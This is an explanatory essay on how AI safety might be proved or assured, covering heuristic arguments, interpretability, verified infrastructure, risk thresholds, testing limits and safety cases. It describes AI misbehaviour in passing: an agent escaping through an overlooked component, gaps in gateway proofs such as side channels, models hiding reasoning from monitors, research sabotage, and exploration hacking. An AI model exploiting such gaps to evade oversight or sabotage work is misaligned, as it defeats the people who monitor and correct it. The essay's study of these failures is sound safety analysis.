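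Suppose one event has a probability of 0.3 and another 0.2. Knowing nothing else, one can prove only that the probability of both happening is between 0 and 0.2. A heuristic argument estimates it as 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Now suppose someone finds a common cause, with a probability of 0.1, that always produces both events. If the events are otherwise independent, the estimate rises to about 0.12. Another argument could change the estimate again, whereas a proof stays valid whatever else people discover.

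In the tiny network discussed earlier, for example, each neuron is positive half the time if $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If we treat the neurons as independent, we estimate that both are positive a quarter of the time and that $y$ exceeds 1 with a probability of 12.5%. When we account for the neurons responding to opposite signs of the same input, the estimate falls to the correct value of 0. The first estimate was reasonable given the information used but badly wrong, so the method's accuracy depends on how well we search for correlations.

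A heuristic argument could in principle use a network's parameters to estimate the rate of failures too rare to find by testing. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million tests will almost certainly miss it. Wu and Hilton compared several estimation methods on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Deliberately searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked best. Extrapolating from the network's internal values, which is closer to a heuristic argument, did worse but still beat ordinary sampling.

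In 2025 Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* stated one of the Center's underlying hopes as an exact conjecture. It concerns random circuits that reversibly scramble strings of $3n$ bits. For $n = 5$, 1,024 inputs end in five zeros. About 32 of their outputs should also end in five zeros, and the chance that none do is less than one in a hundred trillion. If a circuit has no such outputs anyway, one suspects a reason. The conjecture is that some fast checking procedure accepts a suitable short explanation for every circuit with this property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. The explanation does not have to be a proof. If the conjecture is false, some striking regularities in circuits have no short explanation that such a checker could accept, and the same might be true of neural networks.

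Since 2025, the Center has pursued a more practical aim, which is to estimate a network's average output from its parameters at least as accurately as sampling (running the network on random inputs) does with the same amount of computation. Its researchers have managed this for wide networks with random parameters. Trained networks are harder because training creates correlations, which the presumption of independence ignores. In January 2026 the Center released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge. One of them has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. At the time, it was still an open problem to estimate that network's accuracy from its parameters as well as sampling does.

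432 parameters is a soberingly small size, although even that many can be hard to understand if no person designed them. Heuristic arguments are currently a research programme with some theorems and conjectures, and nobody can use them to support a safety claim about a deployed model.

### How far understanding has got

Compact proofs need a faithful explanation of the network, and the teams that have worked longest on such explanations have become less ambitious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

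Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a network's internal activity into text, and it uses monitors based on them in production. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but they are becoming more necessary because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

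A partial explanation can be enough to catch a model planning something, but not enough for a compact proof, which has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Neither team has shown that complete explanations are impossible, and Lindsey's reasons for putting that goal aside include the urgency of current problems as well as its difficulty. But proofs of this kind will not cover leading models soon unless someone, perhaps an AI, takes up the work these teams have put aside.

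### The code around a model

For now, most of what engineers can prove about a deployed AI system concerns the ordinary software around the network. This software stores the model's parameters, isolates its experiments and decides which of its requests to carry out. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods experts about this software in June 2026. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises their question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

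Suppose an AI agent can send email only through a gateway program, and the company wants the agent to write only to approved addresses. An engineer can prove that the gateway sends a message only if the address is on the approved list. As in guaranteed safe AI, no one needs to understand how the network works, because the proof holds for any output. It would therefore still hold if the model were replaced with a more capable or a hostile one. The same approach works for properties such as "no payment above $100 goes out without a signature".

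Tolmach and Klaus report that a member of Anthropic's staff used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They add that finding these bugs does not prove the remaining code correct. Other researchers want to restrict a model's output as it is produced. A 2026 keynote at PLDI, a programming languages conference, described using formal specifications to guide what a model generates and building agents that provably keep to stated constraints.

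The gateway proof has gaps that a capable agent might look for. It covers only messages that pass through the gateway, and OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a component whose other uses the testers had overlooked. It also doesn't cover side channels, such as timing or power consumption, which the mathematical description leaves out. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues more generally that proof removes attacks on the gap between a program and its specification, but not attacks through side channels or the gap between the specification and the world. That is a large gain if the gap between program and specification was the easiest to attack, as it has been for most software.

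The gateway cannot judge whether an email is honest, so an agent writing to an approved address can still mislead the recipient. A stricter gateway would need a definition of misleading text, or another neural network to recognise it. A proof about the surrounding code can establish limits on whom the agent can contact and what it can spend or delete. Whether the agent acts well within those limits depends on the agent's own neural network, for which the available evidence is tests, monitors and partial explanations.

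## Deciding how much assurance is enough

If an AI system can't be proved safe, someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead. Proposed standards for acceptable risk range from a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction to an even chance of killing a billion people. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare advanced AI with. Someone who compares it with a nuclear reactor will want the risk to be very low, while someone who expects a rival to build a less safe system next year may accept a much higher risk.

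### Limits from nuclear power and aviation

Regulators of other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. In Britain, the risk of death from a nuclear plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An operator can therefore justify a risk of 1 in 100,000 by the cost of reducing it further, but cannot justify a risk of 1 in 1,000 that way.

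The usual requirement for a critical system on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in its 30-year lifetime, so a system that just meets the requirement has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so if the limit were ten times looser, fleets would regularly lose aircraft.

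The same method could produce a limit for AI. Suppose governments would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years, and developers release 1,000 advanced models in that time. Each release could then carry a risk of at most 1 in 10 million. Dalrymple and colleagues would like society to set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size, ideally after collective deliberation. They point out that strict limits can become achievable as theory improves. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate is now under 0.4% per decade.

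The aviation figure is less solid than it sounds because it excluded software faults. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall paraphrasing the official position on aircraft software: regulators require a very low probability of failure, but nobody can demonstrate it in practice, so they accept another, insufficient method. Regulators mainly check how carefully engineers wrote and tested the software.

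The designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, set a less demanding reliability target for their software. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reports that the reactor's protection system as a whole had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, but the limit for its software was only 1 in 1,000. A separate system without software provided the remaining reliability. An AI developer can similarly restrict what a model can reach, so that a catastrophe requires both the model and the restrictions to fail.

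### Putting a number on catastrophe

Russell has argued for years that AI developers should face the same demands as the makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before they release it. He thought "safe" was too vague for a legal requirement, so he proposed starting with proofs that a system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. Engineers might prove that the software around a model blocks every route by which it could copy itself, but proving that it will not defame anyone would be much harder, because the proof would require a formal account of what is true of every real person.

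In a later article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The article cites estimates of the chance of catastrophe from people who run AI companies: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

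On these figures, Russell is understating the gap. A 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year, which is between one million and ten million times his limits. Those limits are also generous by nuclear standards. A one in 100 million chance a year of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year, while a one in ten million chance a year of a meltdown that would kill a thousand people amounts to 0.0001 deaths a year. Someone could defend the difference by arguing that AI will bring far greater benefits than a power station, but Russell's figure is a judgement about what people should tolerate, not the result of a calculation. NDTV quotes him urging governments to make such judgements themselves by setting acceptable levels "for each type of consequence".

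Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly supported the first nuclear test in 1945 because he put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. PC Gamer quotes Tegmark as saying that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He estimated the Compton constant at 90%.

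Tegmark and his co-authors studied games in which a weaker AI has to supervise a stronger one, for instance by finding a flaw the stronger one has hidden in code. When the stronger model was rated 400 points higher on the scale used for chess players, the supervisor succeeded between about 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. They write that such results would serve as an estimate of the real risk only if the settings were more realistic. The constant also covers only a single attempt at control. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% risk and developers released two generations a year, people would have only a 67% chance of still being in control after 20 years.

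Compton could use nuclear physics, but no comparable theory predicts what an untested AI will do, so most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are opinions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough figures anyway, on the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is also a choice, somebody has to decide using whatever estimates exist.

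An obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) still reported odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. The reply works for now, but it would be weaker if developers had brought the credible estimates down to one in a million and critics still objected.

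AI companies mostly avoid such numbers and instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a phrase like "meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon describes a real danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 7% on setting a risk tolerance, and recommended stating the largest acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add precautions, but not to decide how much risk may remain afterwards.

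### Scientific consensus and public consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence development. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no numerical threshold for either condition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories ranged from AI pioneers to the political strategist Steve Bannon. By 2026 the institute listed about 134,000 signatures.

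Requiring a scientific consensus prevents a developer from being the only judge of its own work, and requiring public support gives a say to the people who would bear the risk. A superintelligence with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster could still fail the second requirement if people didn't want it.

The statement doesn't specify what evidence should convince the scientists, how many of them have to agree, or how anyone would measure public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Since nobody yet knows how to meet that demand, the proposal would work as a ban for now.

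An accompanying poll found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark's claim that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence" goes further than the poll, because some of that 95% might be happy with a regulated race.

### Comparing the risk with the alternatives

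In 2022 Yudkowsky described a much looser bar. He wrote that he wasn't asking for provable alignment or certainty, and would accept a powerful AGI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people while completing one "pivotal" task, meaning one that would stop anyone else from building a more dangerous system. He expected existing methods to almost certainly kill everyone, so he considered even this a huge improvement. He was describing how far the field was from meeting an easy target, and MIRI's later refusal to demand a proof is consistent with that. It would be a mistake to quote the figure as a level of risk he thinks developers may impose on people.

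When developers argue that others will build the technology first, they are comparing the risk of going ahead with the risk of waiting. In Fortune (2026), Russell says he believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Suppose a company thinks its own system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's system 20%. If the rival is certain to build its system unless the company builds first, going ahead halves the risk. But if governments have a 60% chance of stopping everybody, waiting carries a risk of 8% (40% of 20%), which is lower than the 10% risk of going ahead. The argument also requires the company to be right that it is safer than its rivals, who probably believe the same about themselves.

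*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many developers consider "marginal risk", the extra risk compared with some baseline, but choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever competitors have already released, each new model can add a little risk and still be judged acceptable. Fifty releases that each add a tenth of a percentage point would raise the total risk by five points, even though each release looked reasonable on its own.

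Waiting also does harm, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much. His answer depends heavily on whose lives count. In 2003 he argued that if every possible future person matters, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, he considered only people alive now. If they have 40 years left on average and superintelligence would give them 1,400, building it increases their expected lifespan as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%.

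That calculation compares building now with never building, but the more realistic choice is between building now and waiting another year. About 0.75% of people die each year, so if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a year's delay helps people alive today only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Early safety research might achieve that. Reducing the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% would not justify a year's delay, so this reasoning would never support insisting on Russell's limit.

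Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. But a patient can refuse surgery, whereas a few companies would be imposing this risk on everybody. The result also relies on the 1,400 years, which nobody can promise. His two papers are most useful for showing that careful arithmetic cannot settle how much assurance is enough until people agree on whether future generations count.

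### How far testing can reach

Once someone has chosen a limit, they need evidence that a system meets it. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. When that chance is only 5%, a clean record is fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below $p$. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a certain complication can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the complication rate is below 1%.

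| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time needed if each trial is one hour of running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would still not be enough to estimate the rate well.

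AI developers have an advantage here, because a popular model can run as a million copies at once, which together would complete three billion hours in 125 days. This could be useful evidence about a fault that people would notice and survive. But the trials are not independent in the way the formula assumes, because every copy has the same parameters. Something that hasn't happened yet, such as a particular news event, might make all of them misbehave on the same day. The record also applies only to the model that was deployed, and it comes too late to help with the decision to release it.

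Simulated tests are cheaper and can take place before release. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast computers had made it feasible to simulate very long test runs, but that other doubts then become more important. Testers have to trust both the simulator and whatever decides whether each answer was right. An AI model may also detect that it is in a simulation.

Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns, because testing reveals the most frequent faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious engineer would restart the count of failure-free trials after each fix. The same applies to an AI developer who retrains a model to remove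 a fault.

An observer with no other information should expect even less from a clean record than the 3/n rule might suggest. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief, to show that after $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of lasting another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance that it will run another million is about 0.1%. An observer can be much more confident than this only if they had good reasons for confidence before the test began.

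A developer's past success is a weak reason to believe its next model will be safe. If somebody starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed $n$ times out of $n$, the chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After eight safe models in a row, this gives a 90% chance that the ninth is safe, but only if the ninth resembles the others, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

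Several layers of protection help less than people expect. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions, and all the misses come from the hardest tenth of cases, where each monitor misses 1%. Both will then miss 1 in 100,000, ten times as many as if their failures were unrelated, even though neither monitor influences the other. Butler and Finelli found no way to justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that critical systems need. Experiments had shown that separately written versions of the same program tend to fail on the same inputs.

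### When the argument itself may be wrong

A formal proof covers every case at once, which seems to avoid these limits, but the proof itself may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that if it turns out to be wrong, people know nothing about the system's real failure rate, which might be very high or very low. In 2011, they complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

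Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such mistakes do to small probabilities. Let $r$ be the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is sound, $s$ the chance if it is flawed, and $q$ the probability that it is flawed. The overall risk is then

$$(1-q)\,r + q\,s.$$

A safety report supplies only $r$.

Suppose a proof puts the chance of failure at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the proof is flawed, in which case the system fails 1% of the time. The risk from a flawed proof is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. This makes the total risk about 10,000 times the figure in the proof, and nearly all of it comes from possible flaws in the proof. The table shows how much different improvements would reduce the risk.

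| Improvement | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| The proof gives one in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| A backup reduces failures after a flawed proof from 1% to 0.01% | about 1 in 10 million |
| A second, independent argument, equally strong and equally likely to be flawed | about 1 in 90 million |

A developer who has reached this floor should therefore stop refining the proof and work on backups or on a separate argument. Physicists made separate arguments for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The first was that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. The second was that black holes that didn't evaporate would probably be unable to lose their electric charge. The third used the long lives of dense stars to show that even stable, neutral black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

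A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An important safety argument in physics has also failed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States in 2000, physicists estimated that the chance of it turning the Earth into "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

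The accelerator had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the original report's argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected the argument and arrived at an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. As with many flawed proofs in mathematics, the conclusion held, but the people who had relied on the original report had been less justified than they thought.

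Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into mistakes of theory, model and calculation. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model ignored how one form of lithium would behave. Machine checking can almost eliminate mistakes of calculation but does nothing about the other two. If the chance of a calculation error falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million while the chance of a bad model stays at 1 in 100, the total chance of a mistake hardly changes.

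*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reprints a recollection by the mathematician Richard Hamming, in which a colleague asked him to check a calculation of the probability that a test bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The colleague wanted him to check only the arithmetic. Hamming found it correct, but he doubted the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen because no experiment had reached the necessary energies.

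A mistake could make the true risk lower or higher than the report's figure, but when the figure is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reason that nobody knows of any way in which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Their method may itself be mistaken. But if a report's estimate is one in a billion and their method's is one in a million, someone who thinks the method has only a 10% chance of being right should still put the risk at about one in ten million.

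The weakest part of the method is $s$, the risk if the argument is flawed, because it is usually a guess. For a particle accelerator, $s$ may be tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference in Oxford put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below $10^{-40}$. That figure can't be taken literally, because the chance that some assumption behind it is wrong is much higher, but few physicists expected a disaster even in that case.

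Many AI researchers think superintelligence would be dangerous unless there were some special reason for it to be safe. If $s$ is 10%, meeting Russell's limit of one in 100 million would require an argument with less than a one in ten million chance of a flaw. No single argument about a new technology deserves that much trust. A developer could meet the limit only with several arguments that would not all fail together, or with safeguards that keep working when the main argument is wrong.

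### Who has to prove what

Evidence will rarely settle whether an advanced AI is safe, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Russell places it on developers, as do Dalrymple and colleagues for systems above some level of risk or capability. Legislators have mostly been unwilling to go that far.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about the most expensive AI models. An earlier version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. In August, after criticism from AI companies, legislators changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

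The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" would have mattered. To give reasonable assurance, a developer needs grounds for believing something about the model. Reasonable care is about the developer's conduct, which courts usually judge by asking what a sensible person would have done in the same position. A company that took every precaution known to the industry would have taken reasonable care, but it couldn't give reasonable assurance if it still had no idea whether its model was safe.

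Reasonable care can be a strict standard. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios. Most owners didn't carry them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless. The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later proposed that a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a precaution would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people. If each life is worth $10 million, a figure close to those that US agencies use, the precaution is necessary at any cost below $800 billion. However, courts normally apply this standard after an accident, when somebody sues, so it gives little protection against a disaster that would kill everyone who could sue.

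The laws now in force require companies to describe and manage their risks. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developers choose the thresholds, and the law sets no maximum probability. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI as an unacceptable risk and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it doesn't set a numerical limit either.

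A draft US bill that became public in October 2026 would place the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had been circulating the bill in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. One argument for such a rule is that officials who could block a model without evidence might do so for political reasons or to favour a competitor. But the rule would also allow models whose dangers nobody has yet demonstrated.

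Suppose a developer runs 10,000 realistic trials of a new model and sees no catastrophic behaviour. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Under Russell's rule, the developer may not release the model, because it has not shown a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in 100 million. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court might one day ask whether a careful company would have run more trials. Under the October draft, the release goes ahead because the government has no failure to show a judge.

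## Building a safety case where proof runs out

When no proof covers a whole system, a developer can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to write and share them, and consider using them to judge whether companies comply with future rules. A safety case can include a formal proof, but it must also justify everything the proof assumes.

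### From one claim to several

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in critical computer systems, set out a strict version of the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). For example, the AI agent behind the email gateway from an earlier section might handle a company's customer records.

The company first states the top claim and the conditions of use: for the next six months, on this server and with these tools, the agent will not email customer records to anyone who isn't entitled to see them. It then splits the claim into sub-claims:

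1. Every email the agent sends goes through the gateway.
2. The gateway delivers only to addresses on the approved list.
3. Everyone on the list is entitled to see the records.

If all three are true, the top claim must be true. Bloomfield and Rushby want most steps to be deductive in this way, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a particular sub-claim. Where the sub-claims don't strictly imply the conclusion, the author has to add a side-claim explaining why they are enough. A typical side-claim is "We have thought of every way the agent could cause serious harm", which is usually much harder to support than anything else in the case.

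Each sub-claim then needs evidence. For the first, engineers can inspect the network settings and try to send email by other routes. For the second, they can give a machine-checked proof. The third rests on the expert judgement of somebody who knows the customers' contracts.

The next step is to look for defeaters, meaning reasons to think the argument fails. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a log of an email that reached an unapproved address. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the engineers tested a copy of the server that had different network settings, their tests are no evidence about the real one.

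The author has to refute each defeater, change the system to remove it, or record it as a residual doubt that someone accepts. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for stopping is indefeasibility, which means the author should be confident that no new information would overturn the conclusion. Authors are poor judges of that, so other people should attack the argument and try to build a case for the opposite conclusion. An outsider might notice that the agent can also put customer records in a shared document. All three sub-claims would still be true, and so would the top claim, because it mentions only email. The company would have to widen the claim and do more work to support it.

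### Adding up confidence

Suppose experts are 95% confident in each of the three sub-claims. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all are true is $0.95^3$, or about 86%. If they aren't, the chance of at least one being false still can't exceed the sum of the three separate chances, so the total is at least

$$1 - (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 85\%.$$

The probability that all three sub-claims are true can't exceed 95%, and it reaches 95% only if the same circumstances would make all three false. Dependence therefore makes fairly little difference when a safety case relies on every claim in a short list. The length of the list matters more. With twenty independent sub-claims at 95% each, the probability that all are true is only about 36%, and without independence the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

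Dependence matters far more for backup checks, like the two monitors in the previous section. If each misses 1% of dangerous actions, 1 in 10,000 gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but 1 in 100 does when they miss exactly the same actions. Even if only a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are unrelated, about 1 in 900 gets past both. A developer who wants credit for a second check therefore needs evidence about how often both miss the same action, which is harder to collect than evidence about how well each works alone.

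All of these calculations start from numbers that somebody has to supply. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal that avoids probabilities and instead counts defeaters, which are objections to the case. An author who has found $y$ defeaters and resolved $x$ of them reports a score of $x|y$. Confidence is supposed to rise as the author resolves more, but the method doesn't define by how much. A careless author can also get a better-looking score. One who thinks of three objections and answers them all scores 3|3, while one who finds twenty and answers nineteen scores 19|20 and may well have the safer system. The score also doesn't show whether the unanswered objection is trivial or fatal.

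Assurance 2.0 lets experts assign subjective probabilities to the supporting argument, but treats defeaters and residual doubts separately. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can capture confidence in an assurance case.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case was that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, but the evidence for this had a defeater. To see how the method would proceed, the researchers assumed that only a minor doubt remained, about how quickly monitoring detects attacks, not whether it does. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is to ignore such a doubt when weighing the evidence. The researchers also found that the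 method doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, so its users have to propose their own thresholds.

In that example, the weight given to the evidence depended on someone's judgement that the doubt was minor, and whether the claim passed would depend on someone's choice of threshold. People still have to make both decisions under Assurance 2.0, but the method makes them visible. The resulting number is a weak basis for a claim such as "this model is 97% safe", but it can still show where to work. If the three sub-claims about the email agent stood at 99%, 99% and 80%, the total would be about 78%, assuming they are independent. Raising both of the stronger ones to 99.9% would bring the total only to about 80%, whereas raising the weakest to 95% would bring it to about 93%. The company would therefore gain more by working on the weakest sub-claim than by perfecting the gateway proof.

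### A safety case built on debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, has published a safety case for a system that doesn't exist yet. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, somewhat better than people do. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It sends out something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research in ways its supervisors can't detect, for instance by faking data.

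The company trains the agent by having it debate a copy of itself. One player, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. They follow a single line of disagreement down to a question small enough for a person to settle, and an AI model that imitates human judges decides it. The designers want honest answers to earn the most reward.

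The safety case has four main claims. First, training has brought both players close to the best possible play. Second, when they play that well, the agent's answers are rarely wrong. Third, continued training during use keeps errors rare. Fourth, errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome. The table shows the support each claim would need.

| What the case must show | Support that Buhl and colleagues propose | Status |
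|---|---|---|
| Good play is possible with realistic computing power | A proof | Theorem |
| Training has settled down | Diminishing returns from further training, and outputs that look reasonable | Empirical evidence |
| It has settled on the best play, not something worse | Guarantees that the players haven't avoided rewarding strategies | Open problem |
| A single line of debate gives nearly the same answer as exploring every line | A proof | Theorem |
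| Exploring every line would give true answers | Theoretical arguments and trials with human judges | Empirical bet |
| Small errors in the players' probabilities don't change the answer | None yet | Open problem |
| Errors stay rare during use | Regular retraining on the same game | Empirical bet |
| Sabotage takes more errors than the agent can make in one run | Expert analysis of threats, and a calculation | Expert judgement plus arithmetic |

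The sketch shows where both theorems about the game belong but doesn't supply them. Buhl and colleagues had a particular set of rules in mind, which was still unpublished when they wrote. The rules have to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither player can find with a feasible amount of computation. In older versions of debate, a player who couldn't point to the flaw lost, so a dishonest player could use such an argument to avoid defeat. The new rules are meant to make this a losing strategy.

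Even with both theorems, nobody would know whether ordinary training finds the best play. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that players can compute the best strategies quickly in a related class of games, but they call this weak evidence because debate doesn't belong to that class.

The largest gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. A player might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Its scores would then level off just as they would if it had reached the best play. One possible test is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover probably wasn't benefiting from counterarguments that the estimator had withheld. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas, but they don't know how to get a reliable guarantee. They say that treating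 exploration hacking as the main danger at this point is "mostly a hunch", and they leave the evidence box for it blank.

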